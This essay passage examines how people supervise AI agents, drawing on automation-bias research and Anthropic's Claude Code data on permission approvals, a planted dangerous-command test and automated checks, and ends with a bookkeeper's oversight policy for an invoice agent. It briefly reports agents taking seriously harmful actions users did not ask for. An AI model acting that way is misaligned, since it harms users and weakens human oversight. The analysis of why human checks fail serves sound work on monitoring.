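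The bookkeeper would be complacent if the agent got worse and she kept using her old estimate of its reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well an aid performs and fall back on their earlier judgement of it. This is a conjecture, since the participants in that study had only one task. If it is right, the bookkeeper could stop updating her trust in the agent during a busy month without ever dismissing any evidence.

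### Acting on wrong advice

Complacency mostly concerns what a system fails to point out, but a system can also point out something false. Automation bias is a tendency to give a system's advice too much weight, which can lead people to overlook a problem it hasn't mentioned or act on one that doesn't exist. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots saw a message reporting an engine fire, although the other instruments showed a normal engine. They all shut the engine down, and many later remembered further signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

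In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested the two kinds of failure separately. They let people get used to an aid that worked, then had it give either wrong advice or none. The bookkeeper's agent could go wrong in the same two ways. It could fail to flag a duplicate invoice, or it could tell her that a forged change of bank details matches the supplier's records, in which case she would have to overrule it.

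Even doctors trained in AI can find it hard to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which such doctors could choose to consult a language model. One group received sound recommendations, and the other received some that were wrong. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), identifies the model as ChatGPT-4o. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis they ranked first.

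The doctors' training did not protect them, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. But the gap between the groups overstates how far the bad advice misled them. Doctors who received a wrong recommendation also lacked the correct one that the other group had, so they would probably have done worse on those cases even if they had ignored the model.

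Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing clinicians who used AI with unaided clinicians, in a study of written cases that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, and showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

The randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) seems more reassuring. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI assistance. Only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) showed a fall in accuracy after they used the AI, and more showed an improvement. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

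However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, and the pathologists could adopt a wrong prediction only in those. If all 12 harmful cases fall among the 120, as the definition implies, the pathologists were misled in a tenth of the cases where the AI was wrong. That is still a fairly good result, possibly because a pathologist has the evidence in front of her whether or not she consults the AI, while the bookkeeper has to find the delivery note.

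These trials show that wrong advice can mislead professionals. None of them followed people over months of use, so they don't show whether the same professionals become easier to mislead as they get used to a system. Data on programmers come closer to showing this.

### What an approval rate leaves out

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex. This may well be true, but the approval rate does not establish it, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful person would approve too.

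Suppose two programmers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and each refuses 30. The first refuses all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones that he would rather handle differently. The second refuses 30 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so to tell them apart, an observer needs the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous requests each refused.

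Besides the detection rate, the observer should know how often each programmer refuses safe requests, because a programmer who refused everything would detect every danger but get no work done. Someone who refuses dangerous and safe requests equally often isn't distinguishing between them.

Anthropic cites another figure as a sign of inattention. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* explains that the company introduced this feature partly because users sometimes tune out repeated requests. The contrast shows that users don't approve everything, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and then have no reason to refuse any of the small steps that carry out the design she chose.

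Many users have also turned off some permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests. The 97% therefore leaves out many commands users approved in advance, probably including some of the most routine ones. It also leaves out risky commands that a broad rule happened to cover.

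### Dangerous commands planted among safe ones

To measure whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

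Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These figures are much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, because every tester faced a request that they should have refused. At a 5% refusal rate, they may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests, most of which are safe, so testers who refused at random at about that rate would have caught nearly as many dangerous commands. The comparison is rough, since the testers were different people doing different work.

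Either complacency or tiredness could explain the decline from 17% to 5%, and the experiment can't separate them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had reached 50 requests by the time they saw the command may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

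About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the beginning of the session. If the approval rate had stayed there, testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed most of them. Growing used to requests during the session therefore explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their own work, and others may not have understood the command.

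The testers also had less to lose than a programmer at work, since the code wasn't theirs. A person who might delete her own firm's records would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was assessing them, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to support replacing most permission requests with its own automated check, and it says teams that adopted the check produced about 25% more code submissions. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% with the automated check. This suggests that users miss harmful actions in their own projects too. But an AI model graded the harm, and users who keep manual approval may do riskier work, so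 inattention may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment suggests that approving a payment is not always an effective check. If the bookkeeper approves a hundred payments in a day from one-line summaries, by the end she may be no more likely to stop a forged one than the testers were after their fiftieth request. At a detection rate of 5%, the agent would also stop saving her money, based on the earlier estimate of her costs.

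### From approving to interrupting

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had given a more favourable account of how programmers change with experience. It analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

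Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic suggests that beginners supervise by approving each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are still paying attention but check differently.

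The two rates don't show that people are still paying as much attention, although this interpretation is plausible. It describes how people supervise competent colleagues. A manager doesn't usually approve each sentence of an experienced clerk's letter.

A user who is asked to approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she seldom needs to interrupt the agent. If she turns approvals off, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so she will probably interrupt more often even if she is paying less attention. Suppose each turn has ten permission requests and she refuses 3% of requests, independently of one another. She will refuse at least one request in about 26% of turns. If she then turns approvals off and interrupts 9% of turns, she is interrupting more often than before but intervening only about a third as often overall.

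Users also interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, they had already got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, only about 3% of their turns end with an interruption to correct the agent or add context.

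The comparison is also between different groups of people. Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, and it covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. The rates are also averages over everyone with similar experience, so the extra interruptions could come largely from sessions in which experienced users still approved each step.

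Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Some of the change may therefore come from users adjusting the product to suit them.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It is reasonable to intervene less if fewer things go wrong. But we can't treat both the rise in interruptions among customers and the fall in interventions among staff as evidence of good supervision without knowing how many errors there were to catch. As with the approval rate, we don't know what share of the errors people noticed.

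The two posts also describe the user differently, as an active monitor with well-honed instincts in February and as someone who clicked through requests by reflex in August. Both descriptions support asking users for fewer approvals, which makes the product more convenient. Both could still be true, even of the same person, but a reader should want evidence from someone who doesn't sell the agent.

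### What people say about their checking

Independent researchers have mostly had to ask users how they behave. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users to test the common assumption that people who trust a system more will check it less. About 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, and 67% agreed that they double-checked its information before acting on it.

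The correlation between reported trust and reported checking was 0.01, where −1 would mean that checking always falls as trust rises. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which rules out a strong or moderate tendency for trusting users to report less checking. Pyae concludes that checking can be a routine that people keep up whether or not they trust the chatbot.

It is still quite possible that people who trust chatbots more tend to check them slightly less. Five participants had given the same answer to every question, which pushes the correlation upwards because anyone who answers this way and scores high on trust also scores high on checking. When Pyae removed them, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Most participants were students, many in computing or engineering, who may often have heard that chatbots make mistakes.

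It is also unclear what they meant by double-checking. Pyae notes that chatbot users can compare an answer with outside sources, generate it again, or ask the chatbot to explain it. Only comparing it with outside sources gives them evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot. People also tend to overstate how often they do what they think they should.

Unlike Pyae's survey, studies that measure performance have found that people who trust an automated system more monitor it less effectively. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites one such study. The two results are compatible because a trusting user could routinely open as many files as a suspicious one, but pay less attention to them and so find fewer errors.

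Some people are ready to do without checks almost at once. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers, tried a tool that helps write reviews of scientific literature. The tool stopped at certain points until the user confirmed its work. After about 15 minutes, participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two chose one of the two highest ratings, 19 chose one of the two lowest, and 22 were neutral.

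Islam and colleagues take this to mean that about a third of the participants would let unverified text stand, but the question was about trust, and someone who trusts a summary may still check it before publishing it under her own name. The ratings do show that people can trust a tool highly without having used it for long. Nobody can learn much about a tool's accuracy in 15 minutes, so these participants must have brought most of their trust with them or formed it from how the tool looked and responded. Those who expected the tool to save them more time also tended to trust it more, although nobody had completed a full review with it, so the link may reflect a general enthusiasm for AI.

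More experienced researchers seem warier. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers think aloud while using AI tools to explore literature. The researchers' trust varied with the task and was easily lost, and they devised their own checks, which often took extra mental effort. Many had learned to do research before AI tools were widely available, so they knew what good work should look like. But people probably question an AI's answers more when they have to explain their thoughts to an observer than when they work alone.

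### Supervision or fading attention

The evidence for fading attention is strongest for tasks where people must approve or watch a long series of nearly identical items that are almost always fine. The flight simulation and the test with planted commands both fit this description, and researchers knew how many faults each contained. The evidence that experienced users supervise well is weaker because it includes how often they intervened but not how many errors they missed.

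Both changes can happen in one person. A programmer who notices that she has stopped reading permission requests may sensibly turn them off, since her review was catching very little, and put her effort into testing the finished program. Whether this makes her safer depends on what the tests can catch. Software is unusually well suited to this kind of check because she can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower or take another form in fields where checking an output needs as much expertise as producing it.

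Researchers could test whether experienced users supervise well by planting harmless faults in long, unattended sessions that consenting users run on their own projects. If supervision improves with experience, experienced users should catch more of the faults than beginners, especially the serious ones. If attention fades, they should catch fewer, however often they interrupt. Neither of Anthropic's posts reports such a test. The February data come from real projects but don't show how many faults users missed. The August experiment measured missed faults, but only in single sessions in an artificial environment.

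The bookkeeper gets less warning of errors than a programmer does. A program with a bad fault often crashes, which draws the programmer's attention even if it had wandered, but a duplicate payment doesn't cause a crash, and a forger makes his request look like all the others. If the bookkeeper now opens a file only when a supplier complains or a total looks odd, she may deal very competently with every problem she notices. She could truthfully say that she steps in when something goes wrong and still never have looked at the forged request.

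## How habitual trust can stay open to evidence

If the bookkeeper opens a file only when something looks odd, a good forgery will get past her. If she matches every batch, she loses most of the time the agent saves. As a compromise, she can accept individual batches out of habit but use evidence, at set times and after certain events, to decide whether the office should go on releasing batches that nobody has read.

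### Questions about the batch and questions about the policy

Nguyen's account of trust allows for this, because someone can question a source in general and still accept information from it in particular cases, as Esi does with her memory. Similarly, philosophers can question whether anyone is justified in believing their eyes and still trust their own, unless they start to wonder about a particular case, such as whether the car in front of them is really a car.

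These examples also show how the compromise can fail. The philosophers' doubts will almost certainly never change how they cross the road, and Nguyen says only that general questions may lead to particular ones. A bookkeeper who reads about AI failures every evening and releases every batch the next morning is also asking general questions, but they don't protect her. Her review can make a difference only if she would go back to the files after some possible result, and she should decide beforehand what that result is.

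The article *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason for judging the policy as well as its results. A patient who follows a sound AI system's advice only for convenience may do well but, like the clerk who copied his trust from the bookkeeper, would have followed an unsound one just as readily. The article quotes George Berkeley, who held that rules should aim at the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

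Following a policy also means trusting one's past self. Nguyen points out that people carry past conclusions forward without the reasoning behind them, so they may act on a conclusion without noticing that the reasoning was bad. The bookkeeper is in this position if she no longer remembers why she stopped checking. It would help if she had kept a short note of how many batches she had matched, what kinds of invoice they contained, and which version of the agent had handled them.

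### Vigilance

People usually stay alert to one another without a written policy. In *Epistemic vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that humans depend so heavily on communication that they have a set of mental mechanisms to guard against being misinformed. They think the main danger is other people's interests and honesty, more than their competence, because others sometimes benefit from misleading us.

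Kourken Michaelian questioned whether vigilance matters so much. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because hearers are on their guard. If so, someone who relaxes because everyone around her is honest may remove part of what keeps them honest. This applies to the bookkeeper's vendor and suppliers, who can learn whether anyone opens the files, but it applies less well to the agent, since nobody has shown that its accuracy depends on how alert the bookkeeper is.

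*Caveat Usor*, a short paper whose title means "let the user beware", applies the idea to AI. It accepts that people can trust AI systems in Nguyen's sense, but holds that they should never do so blindly, however well designed the system is. It defines vigilance as a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, perhaps only for a while, when signs of malfunction appear. The bookkeeper is vigilant if a strange total makes her open the file. The paper distinguishes this from actively searching for such signs, which it calls incompatible with trust.

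This kind of vigilance works only if signs of trouble reach her, and a forger tries to leave none. So someone has to check, even if *Caveat Usor* is right that a person who is checking isn't trusting at that moment.

### Healthy distrust

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that it is sometimes right to distrust even a system that meets every technical standard. Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system, certified by independent agencies, to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises premiums accordingly. A customer may still have good reason to distrust the system, because the insurer makes money when the estimates are too high. She may also think that no machine should make such a decision, and better engineering can't remove that doubt.

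They add that trust and distrust can coexist. A user who understands a system might trust it with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it with others. An honest explanation of how the system works might give her more reason to distrust it in some respects, which they consider healthy.

In the insurance example, the customer's distrust may be justified even if the insurer never overcharges anyone. But if good conduct can't reduce her distrust, it seems as closed to evidence as the habits it is meant to correct. The best reply is probably that her distrust responds to evidence about the insurer's interests. It should weaken if the insurer stops profiting from high estimates, or if someone with no stake in them sets the premiums.

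The bookkeeper can use this by asking who gains from each kind of mistake. If the vendor charges for every invoice the agent clears, it earns more when the agent clears doubtful invoices than when the agent holds them for her. She should then check the cleared invoices more closely than the held ones.

### What goes into the policy

A policy needs a limited scope. Nguyen notes that people usually leave the scope of their trust unstated because everyone understands it. Someone who trusts her doctor trusts him about medicine, not jazz. An AI agent has no such familiar role, and Paaßen and colleagues point out that people use general-purpose language models for far more than their developers trained them to do. So the office has to write the limits down. For example, it might let the agent release domestic invoices under 5,000 euros from suppliers it has paid before.

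If the agent decides which invoices fall within the limits, the office is relying on the agent to judge when it should not be relied on. An ordinary rule in the payment software can compare an account number with the one last used, without a language model. Limits also tend to rise over time. After a year without problems, someone will suggest raising the limit to 10,000 euros, although a year of small invoices is weak evidence about how the agent handles larger ones.

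Within these limits, someone should check batches drawn at random. Checks prompted by suspicion miss whatever doesn't look suspicious, and a person who has got used to the agent suspects less and less. Random selection doesn't depend on suspicion, and it also lets the office put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the office handles 1,000 batches a year and checks one in seven, close to the rate recommended in the earlier cost estimate, it checks about 143. If those checks find no errors, the failure rate is below about 2%, at 95% confidence, provided the checker would have noticed any errors.

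If a recurring fault affects ten batches in the year, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of them will be checked.

Some events should reopen the whole question:

- The vendor installs a new version, to which the old record may not carry over.
- A new kind of invoice arrives.
- The office wants to raise the payment limit.
- Another customer reports a failure.

Naming these events in advance can help the office because, in Nguyen's kind of trust, each small warning may be too weak to prompt a question by itself. The bookkeeper could record every complaint and treat the second in any month as a reason for review, even if she doesn't feel worried.

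A review needn't end in distrust. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that a good doctor or a well-tested AI system will sometimes give bad advice, and that a patient can be right to ignore that advice but wrong to disregard the source altogether. The list of events that prompt a review can fail because the vendor may change the model without telling anyone, or because the list may be so long that reviews become routine and people sign them off unread.

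Making actions reversible allows time to find mistakes before they become permanent. If the agent's payments leave the bank two days after release, random checks during those two days can stop a wrong payment. When a supplier changes banks, the office can send a small first payment and wait for the supplier to confirm it. Delaying payments can mean losing the discounts some suppliers offer for prompt payment, and the two-day delay helps only if someone checks the payments during that time.

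Finally, other people can make checks that the bookkeeper can't. The vendor can run copies of the agent on staged forgeries, and an outside auditor can find out whether the vendor does so. These checks can't be relied on if everyone assumes somebody else has made them. The office may rely on the vendor's tests while the vendor takes the lack of complaints from offices as proof that its agent works.

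### Interfaces that make people think first

Requiring someone to open a file doesn't make them read it attentively. Designers have therefore tried to build interfaces that interrupt quick acceptance, an approach they call cognitive forcing.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and which similar-tasting one to replace it with. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In three "forcing" designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it. Two other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Some participants answered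 without any AI.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple explanations and 48% of the time with forcing. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with explanations and 27% with forcing. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. For the full decision, including the replacement, agreement with the wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

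Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with simple explanations. Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, so it probably made people slightly worse at accepting good advice.

The experiment's evidence that people dislike being made to think is weaker than its evidence on over-reliance, though designers often cite it to show this dislike. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. But when asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, they gave the forcing designs 3.62 on average and the simple ones 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest sign of a conflict between preference and performance is that people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When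 the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among the rest was not statistically significant.

Later studies have used other tasks and designs, with mixed results:

- Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to count. Everyone answered alone before seeing a language model's advice. Adding a warning, highlighting uncertain words or hinting at the answer reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the warning improved people's ability to tell when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions.
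- *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) had people write answers based on a document. Making them draft their own answer first reduced their use of the AI's text, but forcing did not offset the harm that the AI's false statements did to the quality of the answers.
- Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify a plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. None of the three groups accepted faulty plans significantly less often than people who got no such questions. People who answered both sets rated them the most helpful, although they had not done significantly better.

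*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has found forcing can even make automation bias worse. The bookkeeper's vendor could add a pause before the release button, but she shouldn't expect much from it. The studies were also mostly single sessions, so they can't show whether people get used to the pause too.

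Changing what the agent tells her may help more. *Just Following AI Orders* describes an experiment in which people chose whether to send medical help or police to mental health emergencies. Without advice, their choices showed no racial bias. Given recommendations from a biased algorithm, both clinicians and other people chose police more often for emergencies involving an African-American person. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were more likely to decide without bias if the system described the case instead of telling them what to do. The invoice agent could similarly report that an account number differs from the one used since March, without recommending payment.

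It could also point her to the line in the delivery note that settles the matter. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

### Whether this is still trust

A critic may say that the policy is just verification, because the office checks a sample of the agent's work, as a factory does with its bolts, and "trust" only means accepting the rest unchecked.

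The critic is right that the justification for this policy comes from observation and that habit adds no evidence of its own, so Hume could approve of it. But the samples don't verify everything the bookkeeper relies on, such as how the agent would handle kinds of invoice that have never arrived. She also doesn't consult the sampling results each time she releases a batch. She presses the button and gets on with the payroll, which counts as trust on Nguyen's account.

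*Caveat Usor* suggests the opposite complaint, that a person who searches for signs of failure has stopped trusting. The bookkeeper does have to question a batch while she checks it, or the check is worthless. But Nguyen describes trust as a disposition that can survive an interruption, and the bookkeeper opens this batch because it was selected at random, without particularly doubting it. She may still find it hard to question one batch seriously and ignore the next six. The office can avoid this problem by having the second clerk do the checks.

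The critic's comparison with a factory does point to a danger, because the bookkeeper's working day would feel the same if the office quietly stopped taking samples. The policy therefore needs a record that somebody else reads.

### Who checks the checkers

If other people do the checking, the bookkeeper has to trust them, and she can't verify an auditor's mind any more than she can verify the agent's disposition. She may seem to have only moved the problem from the agent to the auditors.

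Moving trust from an AI agent to another party can still help if that party would fail for different reasons and would lose something by being wrong. Suppose a firm's agent receives an emailed request to pay a supplier into a new account. An auditor chosen and paid by the AI vendor could confirm that the agent passed the vendor's tests, but his verdict depends on those tests, and he may lose a client by criticising them. If someone at the firm instead telephones the supplier on a number from its old records, she reaches a person who knows whether the account has changed and wants the supplier to be paid. A forger whose email fooled the agent would also have to control that telephone line.

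The party that bears the loss has a reason to check even when nobody is watching. Suppose that testing each update against forged requests would cost the vendor 20,000 euros a year and save its customers 100,000 euros in wrong payments. If the vendor has to pay a tenth of its customers' losses, the tests save it only 10,000 euros and it has no financial reason to run them, but if it has to pay half, they save it 50,000 euros and are worth running. The bookkeeper can find the vendor's share in the liability clause of her contract, even if she could never assess the tests herself.

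Making the vendor liable doesn't help with errors that nobody discovers, and a bankrupt vendor won't pay. If the vendor covered every loss in full, the office would also have little reason to check its delivery notes, which the vendor can't see. Each party should therefore check what it can check most easily, and bear part of the loss if it doesn't. The office should compare batches with its own documents. The vendor should test the agent on rare and hostile cases, and an outside auditor whom the vendor can't easily dismiss should confirm that it did.

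According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a patient who can't assess a medical AI system may rely on a regulator's approval if that approval rests on properly designed trials. The bookkeeper may likewise rely on an auditor if the audit covered the version she uses. She is still trusting people she hasn't checked, but a forger must get past several parties with different weaknesses.

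### The bookkeeper's policy

She could write the whole policy on one page:

1. The agent may release domestic invoices under 5,000 euros to suppliers we have paid before, at the same account. The payment software enforces this.
2. If a supplier changes banks, we telephone the number in our old records before reading the agent's view. The first payment to the new account is at most 500 euros, and we send the rest when the supplier confirms it.
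3. Payments leave two days after release. Within that time, the second clerk matches a random one in seven batches with the original documents.
4. Once a month, the manager puts a false invoice into a batch due for checking, and records whether the clerk finds it.
5. After a new version, a new kind of invoice, a reported failure elsewhere or a second complaint in one month, we match the next 30 batches in full. We do the same before raising the limit.
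6. The vendor tells us about every update, tests it on forged requests, and pays half of any loss the agent causes.
7. Permission to use the agent without full checks ends every January unless the manager has read the year's results and renews it.

The fourth rule measures whether the clerk is still paying attention, which people are bad at judging in themselves. The fifth is weaker than it looks, because thirty clean batches, which take the office about a week and a half, rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The last makes forgetting safer, because full checking resumes if everyone is too busy to think about the agent.

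The policy can't protect her from a vendor that secretly changes the model, unless the change causes errors that the clerk happens to find. It doesn't help if a supplier forges both the invoice and the delivery note. It also doesn't show what the agent would do with an invoice that nobody has thought to test.

Suppose the agent has a fault of that last kind and sends a payment of just under 5,000 euros to the wrong account whenever a certain type of invoice appears. If each such invoice arrives in a different batch and nobody complains, about six payments will go out before the clerk's random checks catch the next one, and the firm will have lost nearly 30,000 euros. If the clerk notices only half of the errors in the payments he checks, about 13 will go out, and the loss will be nearly 65,000 euros.
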